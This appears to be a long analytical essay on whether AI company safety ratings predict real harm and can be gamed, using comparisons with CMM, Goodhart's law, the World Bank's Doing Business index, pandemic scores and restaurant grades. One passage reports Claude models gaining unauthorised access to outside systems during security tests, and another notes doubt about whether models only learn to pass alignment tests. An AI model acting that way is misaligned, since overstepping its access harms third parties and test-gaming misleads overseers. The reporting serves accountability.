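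A consistent benchmark might still fail to measure the risk that matters. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier research in which scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general ability. A more able model may score higher on safety while also being more useful to a criminal who gets past its safeguards. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing human control over AI. Companies report results on tests of whether models share their developers' aims, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

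The Future of Life Institute says that benchmark results probably understate current harm, and tells readers to treat them as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture". It lists deaths, self-harm, delusions and damage to education among the harms that benchmarks don't capture well. These are closer to what most people mean by harm than a model's answers to test prompts are.

### Testing a score against later harm

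The direct test is whether companies with better grades go on to cause less harm. The Future of Life Institute's account of its methods describes no such test.

A rough substitute is to compare two domains within its July 2026 edition. Reviewers grade "risk assessment" on the safety tests companies run, while "current harms" comes closer to measuring results. Across the nine companies, letter grades in the two domains correlate at 0.60. But that relationship comes entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do well in both. Among the other six, the correlation is −0.33, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fail on risk assessment but get a C- for current harms. Nine companies are too few to rule out chance, and some reviewers may have graded both domains. This is at best weak evidence that testing leads to better outcomes.

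A proper study would have to compare ratings with harm that occurred after they were given. The July 2026 grades already reflect some incidents, such as people's misuse of Grok. If a researcher compared those grades with incidents from the same period, some of the correlation would arise because the reviewers had marked companies down for those incidents.

The researcher would also need a count of incidents that doesn't depend on how hard each company looks. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests but had missed some. It came across the missing transcripts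 in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

An outside evaluator's involvement thus indirectly raised Anthropic's incident count by a third. A company that had never searched would have reported no incidents and looked safer. Some harms are hard even for the developer to trace. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, and he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used.

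Raw counts would also penalise popular products. Suppose one company has 30 incidents in 3 billion conversations and another has 5 in 100 million. The first has six times as many incidents, but only 10 per billion conversations, compared with 50 for the second. A common way to allow for this is to estimate

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × score + ln(amount of use)

If *b* is negative, companies with higher scores have fewer incidents for the same amount of use. The number of conversations is an imperfect measure of exposure, because an agent that can move money or change software has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that helps with homework.

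The small number of companies is harder to overcome. The next table shows what the threshold of about 0.67 for nine companies means for relationships of different strengths, using a standard approximation:

| True correlation | Chance of a significant result with nine companies | Companies needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 12% | 85 |
| 0.1 | 6% | about 780 |

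The invented but generous figures at the start gave a correlation of roughly 0.1 between documents and recorded harm. If the true correlation were that weak, a study of nine companies would find a significant result barely more often than the 5% of the time expected with no relationship. Detecting it reliably would take about 780 companies, and there are nowhere near that many frontier AI developers. If a study of nine companies found a significant correlation, it would probably be an overestimate, because only estimates of 0.67 or more would count as significant.

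Counting catastrophes would not show whether the scores track harm. If nine companies went three years without one, that would be 27 company-years with no events. By a standard rule of thumb, this is compatible with an annual risk of up to 3/27, or about 11%, for each company, which would be intolerable. The best and worst companies would also have the same count of zero.

### The pandemic preparedness index

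The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, was a composite score of how well countries had prepared for health emergencies. Its six categories were preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and a country's overall vulnerability. Like the AI Safety Index, it combined many indicators of preparation for a disaster that might never happen. COVID-19 began to spread soon afterward, so researchers could compare the scores with deaths.

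Early tests of pandemic preparedness scores gave poor results. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compared two preparedness ratings with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.37 with deaths. Both correlations with deaths were positive, so countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths. By 2022, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests of the Global Health Security index against the pandemic had found that it failed to predict how countries fared, and some had found that countries with higher scores fared worse.

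How well preparedness scores tracked pandemic deaths depended on the length of the observation period. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared one fixed set of scores with death rates in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had lower death rates (−0.55).

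The way countries counted deaths mattered too. A country with plenty of tests and good records records a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths. Suppose it has 1,000 deaths per million people and records 900, while a badly prepared country has 1,500 and records 450. The better-prepared country's official death rate is then twice as high, although its true rate is lower. Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

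*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for these problems one at a time, holding countries' pre-pandemic income constant. The ratios below show how death rates after 300 days changed with each additional 10% on the index. A ratio below 1 means lower death rates in better-prepared countries.

| Measure of deaths | Ratio | Range of uncertainty |
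|---|---|---|
| Deaths that countries reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Estimated total, including unreported deaths | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Estimated total, also adjusted for age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

After both corrections, each additional 10% on the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the uncertainty range for the ratio just reaches 1, which would mean no difference. The association was stronger after 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84.

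A later study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026), used excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be normal for the period. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but there was little relationship from 2022 to 2024. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relationship was not significant in most years, so the index may reflect wealth as much as preparation. But splitting the countries into groups leaves fewer to compare, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The earlier analysis, from 2024, also found its relationship after allowing for income.

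The corrected studies are the fairer test, because there were good independent reasons for both corrections. They suggest that the index contained some information, but not much, about how countries would cope.

The critics' findings are still a reason for caution about AI safety scores. Experts designed the pandemic index carefully, and it agreed closely with another preparedness rating, but neither fact guaranteed that it would predict deaths. The correlation between SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index was about 0.83 for the five companies both covered in late 2025, almost the same as the 0.82 between the two preparedness ratings, but this isn't evidence that either AI safety score predicts harm.

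The defenders' findings are a reason not to dismiss an AI safety score too quickly. If researchers compared grades with the incidents that companies disclose, the most careful companies could come out worst because they search their records and publish what they find. An early test could also mislead, as it did for Europe in 2020. But someone who wants a score to succeed could keep adjusting for use, capability and disclosure until the expected relationship appears, so researchers should publish which adjustments they will make before they see the results.

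Even then, they would lack the records that made the COVID-19 corrections possible. Many governments register deaths whatever the cause, so researchers could estimate how many the official COVID-19 figures had missed. Fraud, self-harm and security breaches have many causes besides AI, victims often don't report them, and investigators may never learn whether an AI system was involved or which company made it. National totals might show a rise in such harms, but not how much of it to attribute to each developer.

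## Can a company raise its score without becoming safer?

A score can track good practice for years and then stop once companies have a reason to care about it. Software contractors had a financial reason, because those without the right CMM level could lose the chance to bid. AI developers so far risk mainly their reputations, but they will have more to lose if buyers or regulators start to rely on the scores.

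### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart encountered this problem at the Bank of England around 1970. The Bank had found a stable relationship between incomes, interest rates and the amount of money people held. It used that relationship to argue that interest rates could control the growth of money without direct limits on lending. After the limits ended in 1971, banks competed for deposits by paying much higher rates, the broad money supply grew far faster than expected, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. In other countries, too, the measure of money that became least reliable was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to guide its policy.

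Steele (1999) writes in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele stresses that the regularity may have been real, but it depended on the institutions in place when researchers collected the data.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to particular questions.

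A score can become less informative even if nobody cheats. Suppose five of ten AI companies are careful, and four of the careful companies and one careless company have published a safety framework. Of the five companies with a framework, 80% are careful. An index then starts giving marks for frameworks, and every company except one careless one publishes a framework. Now only five of the nine companies with a framework are careful, or 56%. No company has lied or become less careful, but having a framework is much weaker evidence that a company is careful than it was before.

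Companies can also raise their scores more deliberately. They can document a practice without adopting it, steer what the assessor looks at, influence the assessor, or move effort from work that nobody measures to work that earns marks.

### A document without the practice

The first CMM assessment, in 1987, was a questionnaire, so a contractor could score well by being skilled at answering questionnaires. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004) quotes Jesse Martak, a former head of a development group at Westinghouse's defence business, as saying that it was "easy to cram for the test". In 1991 the Software Engineering Institute began sending trained lead appraisers to check what companies actually did, and Martak warned his managers that they could not fool a good appraiser.

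Even so, an organisation could pass an appraisal with processes that its later projects didn't use. *DoD and CMMI* (Schaeffer, 2005), a presentation by a senior US Defense Department official, reported that programmes ran at lower maturity levels than their organisations had achieved and advertised. According to *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007), some organisations at Level 3 or above applied their standard processes to new programmes late or not at all. A manager at the car-services company OnStar told Koch that his staff had to teach a manager at a Level 5 supplier how to write a testing plan.

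The department's first figures showed a less serious problem than its complaints suggested. *Achieving the Vision* (Schaeffer, 2006) presented data on 30 defence programmes whose suppliers claimed Levels 3 to 5. In 77% of them, the supplier followed its own processes with only minor lapses. When suppliers did depart from their processes, the main reason was the schedule. But a supplier's level did not correlate with how well the programme kept to its budget or schedule.

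If most suppliers were following their processes, neglect probably doesn't fully explain that lack of correlation. Moving above Level 3 may have made little difference, as Shah and colleagues found for defects. But 30 programmes are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Choosing what the assessor sees

Appraisers usually examined 10% to 30% of a company's software projects. A sample of that size can be adequate, but only if the company doesn't pick it. Suppose that 6 of a company's 20 projects follow the required practices and appraisers examine four. If they choose at random, the chance that all four are good ones is

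6/20 × 5/19 × 4/18 × 3/17 ≈ 0.3%

A company that chooses the sample it is assessed on can raise its score without becoming safer. Schaeffer's 2006 presentation listed as a known problem that sampling was inconsistent and "influenced by appraised organization", but gave no figure for how often this happened.

Managers could also coach employees for appraisal interviews. David Constant, a lead appraiser, told Koch about a company where managers had told all the developers what to say. He stopped the interviews and began naming each interviewee just before their interview. The company turned out to be good enough to get its level without coaching, so an attempt to game an appraisal doesn't prove that the rating was undeserved.

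Every service company Koch interviewed claimed its CMM level for the whole company, although appraisers had seen only a fraction of its projects. Suppliers argued that the higher levels require one standard process across the company, so the sampled projects could represent the rest. This argument is fair for a stable company, but some Indian suppliers were hiring 50 or 60 developers a week, and a CMM level never expired.

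Some claims were false. In 2003, an offshore supplier told a Chicago company that it was at Level 4 when nobody had ever appraised it. Buyers had trouble checking such claims because the Software Engineering Institute did not reveal which companies had been appraised. Most buyers didn't try to check, and the head of one Indian supplier said that fewer than 10% of customers asked for proof.

False claims can also make a good measure look useless. Koch describes a survey of 89 applications in which Reasoning, a software inspection company, found no average difference in defects between companies that claimed a CMM level and companies that did not. The self-described Level 5 companies did worst. Because the companies reported their own levels, false or outdated claims may have hidden a real difference. When Reasoning sent the code back for repair and tested it again, only the code from the companies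 claiming a CMM level had improved.

### Influencing the assessor

One appraiser, whom Koch identifies by a pseudonym, recalled an executive asking her, "How much for a Level 2?" She walked out, but her colleague stayed and the company got its rating. Another appraiser said that some Chinese consultancies promised their clients a level and then expected him to award it. A company could also have one of its own employees lead the appraisal.

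These stories can't show how common the practice was. The Software Engineering Institute acknowledged only one recent case of revoking an appraiser's licence for wrongly awarding a level. Bill Curtis, the CMM's co-author, later told TechTarget that some appraisals had been inaccurate, but more and more were accurate as the institute gained control over appraisers.

The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a business, offers much better evidence. In October 2017 the team behind the index approved a final report that placed China 85th, down from 78th the year before. China's score had improved, but similarly ranked countries had improved more. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member governments, including China, for more capital.

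The Bank later hired a law firm to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, describe three attempts to raise China's rank in the days after the team approved the report:

- Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to include Hong Kong's data, which would have put China 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this for political reasons.
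- The team considered counting only the better of China's two cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of averaging them. This would have raised other countries too.
- Team leaders looked for data points that were open to reasonable dispute and that they could change without much effect on other countries. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes.

The three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, to 78th, although nothing had changed in China. The episode also shows why indicators that depend on judgement are vulnerable. The team chose to change the legal-rights indicator partly because experts disagreed about what a Chinese law meant, so either mark was defensible.

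Machen and colleagues blame pressure from Kim's aides, presumably at his direction, and from Georgieva and an adviser. They found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes and do not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*.

Two years later, a draft list of the most improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. A senior official told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from the top. A check showed Jordan's data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the index measured, and first place would have made the advice look effective. Most of the staff the investigators interviewed raised this conflict of interest. The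 World Bank (2021) discontinued the index on the day it released the investigation.

### Working for the level

A company can also raise its score by doing real work that doesn't matter much. Schaeffer warned in 2005 that some organisations stopped improving once they reached the level that buyers required, and then tended to let their processes slip. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some organisations seeking Levels 4 and 5 applied measurement to just one subprocess, which they warned might have little value to the business or the customer. The measurements could be honest, but making them left staff less time for other work.

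The CMMI's sponsors and the Software Engineering Institute responded to these complaints in version 1.2 of the model, introduced in 2006:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| A level lasted for life | A level expires after three years |
| Buyers could not tell which parts of a company appraisers had examined | Appraisers must list the projects and units examined and the percentage sampled |
| A company's own employee could lead its appraisal | The lead appraiser must come from outside the organisation |
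| Companies announced results that nobody had checked | The institute must review and accept results first |
| New projects skipped the standard process | The model requires projects to use it from the start |
| Companies reached Levels 4 and 5 by measuring unimportant processes | The lead appraiser must confirm that the chosen processes serve the organisation's objectives |

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that these changes had significantly improved the integrity of appraisals, but they gave no figures to show it.

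### Openings in the AI ratings

Companies could easily game SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, because policy text is easy to write and the criteria are public. Stelling and colleagues published suggestions for improving each score, which a company's lawyer could use to redraft its framework. A company that copied the best-rated wording on every criterion would score 54%, the most it could get by copying its peers, even if nobody there changed what they did.

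SaferAI helped G42 with its framework, which then ranked third, though it still scored only 24%. This was a conflict of interest, which SaferAI disclosed, because SaferAI, like the World Bank, was judging work it had advised on. A sceptic can check the published evidence to see whether SaferAI was generous to G42. The help may also have improved the framework by SaferAI's standards, in which case G42 earned its marks.

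One of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index gives companies credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, and another gives credit for endorsing the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a position close to the institute's own campaigning. If reviewers weigh the indicators evenly, each of these two can move a company's overall score by only about 0.07 points, but OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02.

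The survey indicator is easier to defend, because a company that answers is being more open about matters on which there is little public information, such as whistleblowing and its internal use of models. An endorsement might help bring about regulation, but it is weak evidence of how a company tests or protects its models. Companies without a safety framework also got some credit for signing voluntary safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic".

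AI developers can also influence their assessors by paying them. The institute reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, and it considers this a limit on the testers' independence. A tester who hopes for another contract is in much the same position as a CMM appraiser was. Payment alone doesn't show that anyone softened a finding, though, and few outsiders could afford to do this work unpaid. In 2026 the institute began asking companies about their financial and other ties to each tester.

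### Have companies used these openings?

AI developers have skipped many easy ways to raise their scores. Four of the nine companies in the July 2026 index had not published a safety framework, and four did not answer the survey. No company came close to 54% in SaferAI's 2025 ratings. A company determined to raise its scores would probably have started with these easy improvements, so their absence is fairly good evidence that most companies were not trying very hard to do so.

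That may change as the ratings become better known. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He has a motive to believe this, but more than half of the companies answered the latest survey, after showing almost no interest at first.

The most suspicious pattern in July 2026 was that companies had expanded their safety frameworks while weakening an important promise in them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated their frameworks. All except xAI had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, replaced its promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements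 in response to competitors.

This fits Goodhart's law, since a detailed framework is now a poorer sign that a company has committed to anything difficult. But it is weak evidence of gaming. The institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. A company trying to please the reviewers would have kept its promise to pause, because its retreat from that promise troubled them more than anything else in the index. Competition is a more likely explanation for the retreat.

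Companies can also defend these conditions on their merits. A careful developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. The reviewers worry that if every developer may relax its standards when others do, all of them will end up with lower standards. The two companies' proposals left open what would trigger a pause and who would decide.

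Whistleblowing is a clearer example of written policy differing from practice. In the institute's evidence, Meta's written protections for whistleblowers score 6 out of 10, close to the 7 each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Even here, there is no evidence that Meta wrote its policy to raise its score.

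To prove gaming, an investigator would need evidence of motive, such as internal messages about the score, or at least evidence that a company rewrote its framework to match the criteria without changing its conduct. The Doing Business investigators collected about five million documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. People who rate AI developers have far less access, so gaming could be more common than the public evidence suggests.

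### When chasing marks is a good thing

Stelling and colleagues want companies to study their criteria. They argue that public ratings encourage improvement because companies care about their reputations, and that one company's commitment shows others that the same commitment is feasible. On this view, the ratings are meant to encourage "teaching to the test".

Whether a company can raise its score without becoming safer depends on the easiest way to earn each point. If an index rewards a description of a risk committee, a company can earn the point by writing one, even if the committee never meets. Rewarding companies for paying outsiders who report dangerous flaws works better, because the easiest way to earn that point is to pay them, and the company will probably learn about some flaws as a result.

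A written policy can still change what a company does later. Employees who object to a release can point to the company's published promises. California's SB-53 also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so copying an impressive promise from a rival carries some risk. But the deterrent is weak, because the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

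The same law gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer can break a promise to stop work when a model reaches a certain test result, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider" stopping. SaferAI's ratings give firm promises higher marks, but a company's lawyers may well care more about the fine than about a few percentage points.

### When candour costs marks

Clear promises also expose a company to criticism when it changes its mind. Stelling and colleagues favour explicit limits on risk partly because such limits make any later weakening visible. Mistral never published a framework, so nobody could accuse it of weakening one, and the headlines in July 2026 were about the companies that had once promised more. Anthropic still got a better grade for its weakened framework (B-) than Mistral got for having none (F).

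Having no public record of bad conduct did not help companies much either, at least in governance. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had no public record of retaliating against whistleblowers, but all three got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a higher grade, a D-, even though Alibaba had a documented case of dismissing an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault.

OpenAI's experience with outside testing suggests that a company could improve its score by disclosing less. It was the only company to disclose when its outside safety tests took place relative to its own internal use of a model. The testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess these risks earlier. It gave no such advice to the eight companies that had not disclosed their timing, although some of them may do the same or worse. OpenAI still came first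 in risk assessment, but reviewers would have one less fault to find if it left that question blank next year.

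## What are levels and scores useful for, and what design makes them worth using?

A level or score can help a company find weaknesses in its own work, put public pressure on it to improve, or determine whether it may sell a product. A mistake does little harm if the company is only looking for things to fix, but far more if a government relies on a passing mark and stops checking for itself. Evidence that justifies one use may therefore not justify another. The software industry's vocabulary partly reflected this. El Emam and Goldenson note that some people reserved "assessment" for methods an organisation uses on itself and "evaluation" for methods a buyer uses to choose a supplier.

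### Finding things to fix

A company that wants to improve needs a list of its weaknesses, and its total score hardly matters. In SaferAI's ratings, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues suggested how to improve each mark, and a company can act on those suggestions whether its overall score is 34% or 8%. The AI Safety Index also gives advice that a company can evaluate without looking at its grade. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that reviewers recommended that OpenAI do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and "act less adversarially toward alleged victims".

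The company can also correct for the assessor's mistakes. If SaferAI suggests a change because it overlooked a passage in the framework, the people who wrote the framework will notice and ignore the suggestion. But the items on the list still have to be worth doing. According to El Emam and Goldenson, software assessments rest on the assumption that a weaker organisation will become excellent by adopting an excellent one's practices. The CMM studies give that assumption some support, mainly at the lower levels.

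Many organisations do little with the list. At most about 30% of respondents to the CMM survey reported more than moderate success in acting on it, and that figure may be too high because they were judging their own organisations.

### Three rounds of a transparency index

The best record of how AI companies respond to public ratings comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. It scores companies on what they disclose about their main AI models, with one point for each of 100 indicators they meet, such as naming the supplier of their computing power. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, said he hoped the scores would motivate companies "to improve their transparency".

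Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the results of all three rounds:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of the information | Researchers searched public documents | Companies submitted reports | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other 6 |
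| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) is good evidence that an index can get companies to disclose more. In reports written at the researchers' request, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. This information supplied about half the points of three developers. Some of it was fairly minor, as when several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. But a transparency index measures disclosure, so a company that discloses more has improved on what the index measures. More disclosure doesn't necessarily show that a company has improved its safety practice, because it can describe its tests more fully without running better ones.

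The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported it as a real decline, while noting that the criteria had changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and some of the others were deliberately made stricter, so the averages can't show how much of the fall came from companies becoming less transparent rather than from a harder test.

Participation had also dropped. The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025, but only seven submitted reports. Mistral did not submit one, which may partly explain why its score fell from 55 to 18. Meta did, but its score still fell from 60 to 31. Some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

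Average scores on the parts of the index closest to safety were a little higher in 2025 than in 2023. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), companies earned an average of 24% of the available points on risks and 26% on mitigations. The 2025 averages were 32% and 37%, though again for different companies and indicators.

Wan and colleagues note that the five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, public ratings could help enforce a minimum without starting a race to the top. But xAI submitted no report and finished joint last with 14 points, so the threat of a low rank evidently does not motivate every company.

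### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known success for public ratings. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades, which restaurants in most of its cities soon had to display. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that inspection scores then rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas before the grades, hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue.

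Higher scores could have meant only that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They estimated that admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%. The idea behind such an estimate is a triple difference:

effect of grading = (F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere)

F is the change in the logarithm of admissions for foodborne illness after grading began, and D is the same change for other digestive disorders. "Elsewhere" means the rest of California. The first subtraction removes statewide trends in foodborne illness, and the second removes anything that affected digestive admissions generally in Los Angeles.

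*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found another explanation for the fall in admissions. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, and admissions fell as the outbreak faded. The original method also produced nearly the same "effect" in Southern California counties that had never changed their grading.

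Ho and colleagues also found that the original regression left out a term, which forced foodborne and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles to follow the same trend. In their analysis, adding the term reduced the estimated effect of mandatory grades from about 27% to 18%. When they also counted campylobacter, one of the two leading foodborne infections, the estimate fell to about 10% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

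Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply. They acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That may have happened, but the grades can't explain the whole fall, because admissions in Los Angeles had been declining since a peak in 1994.

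Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so grades may well have influenced restaurants and their customers. There is much less reason to believe that they reduced illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions introduced restaurant grades between the original study and 2019, and people cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. If a mistaken estimate of harm could guide policy for over fifteen years in a field with hospital records, a similar mistake about AI safety ratings could last at least as long.

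Publishing ratings can do harm. Ho and colleagues cite research concluding that report cards for heart surgery reduced overall welfare because of how hospitals selected patients.

### What have ratings changed at AI companies?

The clearest effects are again on disclosure. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protect model weights. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protections. Wan and colleagues say their index led some of the eight to disclose, and they were in a good position to know because they handled the companies' submissions. But the two studies covered different companies and used different standards, so it is uncertain whether disclosure increased.

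OpenAI's whistleblowing policy is a weaker example of an index changing a company's behavior than it first appears. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full policy, and that OpenAI had done so only after journalists revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish these policies, also links the publication to those revelations. The institute's account is believable because it had a reason to credit its own index instead. When OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy in January, it said that rigorous debate about AI was essential to safety.

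Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that, in response to the index's survey, the company described its protections against retaliation and said it planned to share more soon. The survey brought out this information, but Anthropic may already have been planning to publish it.

The institute also reported in December 2025 that xAI and Meta had taken meaningful steps towards structured safety frameworks. These steps, too, can't be credited to a rating alone, because companies had begun publishing frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and lawmakers were starting to require them.

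None of these cases shows that a company improved how it tests or protects its models because of a rating. Reputational pressure also did little to preserve the leading companies' promises to pause. Axios reported that the reviewers called the retreat "moving the goalposts", but they criticized it after the companies had acted.

### Using a score to pass or fail a company

A buyer, insurer or regulator might require companies to reach a certain score before selling their systems. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the index's grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. If a government had required at least a C in July 2026, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have passed, Google DeepMind by 0.01 points. All three had a D or D+ for existential safety.

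Even an informative score can leave a buyer worse off if it replaces better checks. Suppose 20 out of 100 suppliers are dangerous, and the score wrongly passes 40% of the dangerous ones. The buyer's own checks miss only 25% of them:

| What the buyer relies on | Dangerous suppliers accepted |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| The score alone | 20 × 0.40 = 8 |
| The buyer's own checks alone | 20 × 0.25 = 5 |
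| Both, if their errors are independent | 20 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 2 |

The score is useful as an extra check. But if the buyer skips its own checks whenever a supplier passes, it accepts eight dangerous suppliers instead of five. An official pass mark would make that tempting and give companies a much stronger reason to game the score.

An insurer also needs to know how likely a loss is and how large it might be. Nobody has shown how many fewer claims to expect from a company with a B than from one with a D. A discount for a higher grade would be a guess until insurers had collected enough claims data to test it.

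The US government is moving towards outside checks without a composite score. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The deadlines follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

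Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts in December may have no agreed minimum to check against for the first month. The standards' requirements will matter more than how quickly companies hire auditors. An auditor can confirm that a company holds a monthly risk meeting, but that will do little good if the meeting has no power over releases.

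### Levels of confidence in an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers. The levels rate how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas CMM levels rated the organisation. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company with an AAL-3 audit may therefore be more dangerous than one with an AAL-1 audit, so readers need to know the auditor's finding as well as the level.

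| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, internal records, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
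| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

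Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 in January 2026 and might be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and they hoped these would become so in early and late 2027 respectively, but only with significant early investment. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and SaferAI, so they know the work well but could also benefit from more demand for it.

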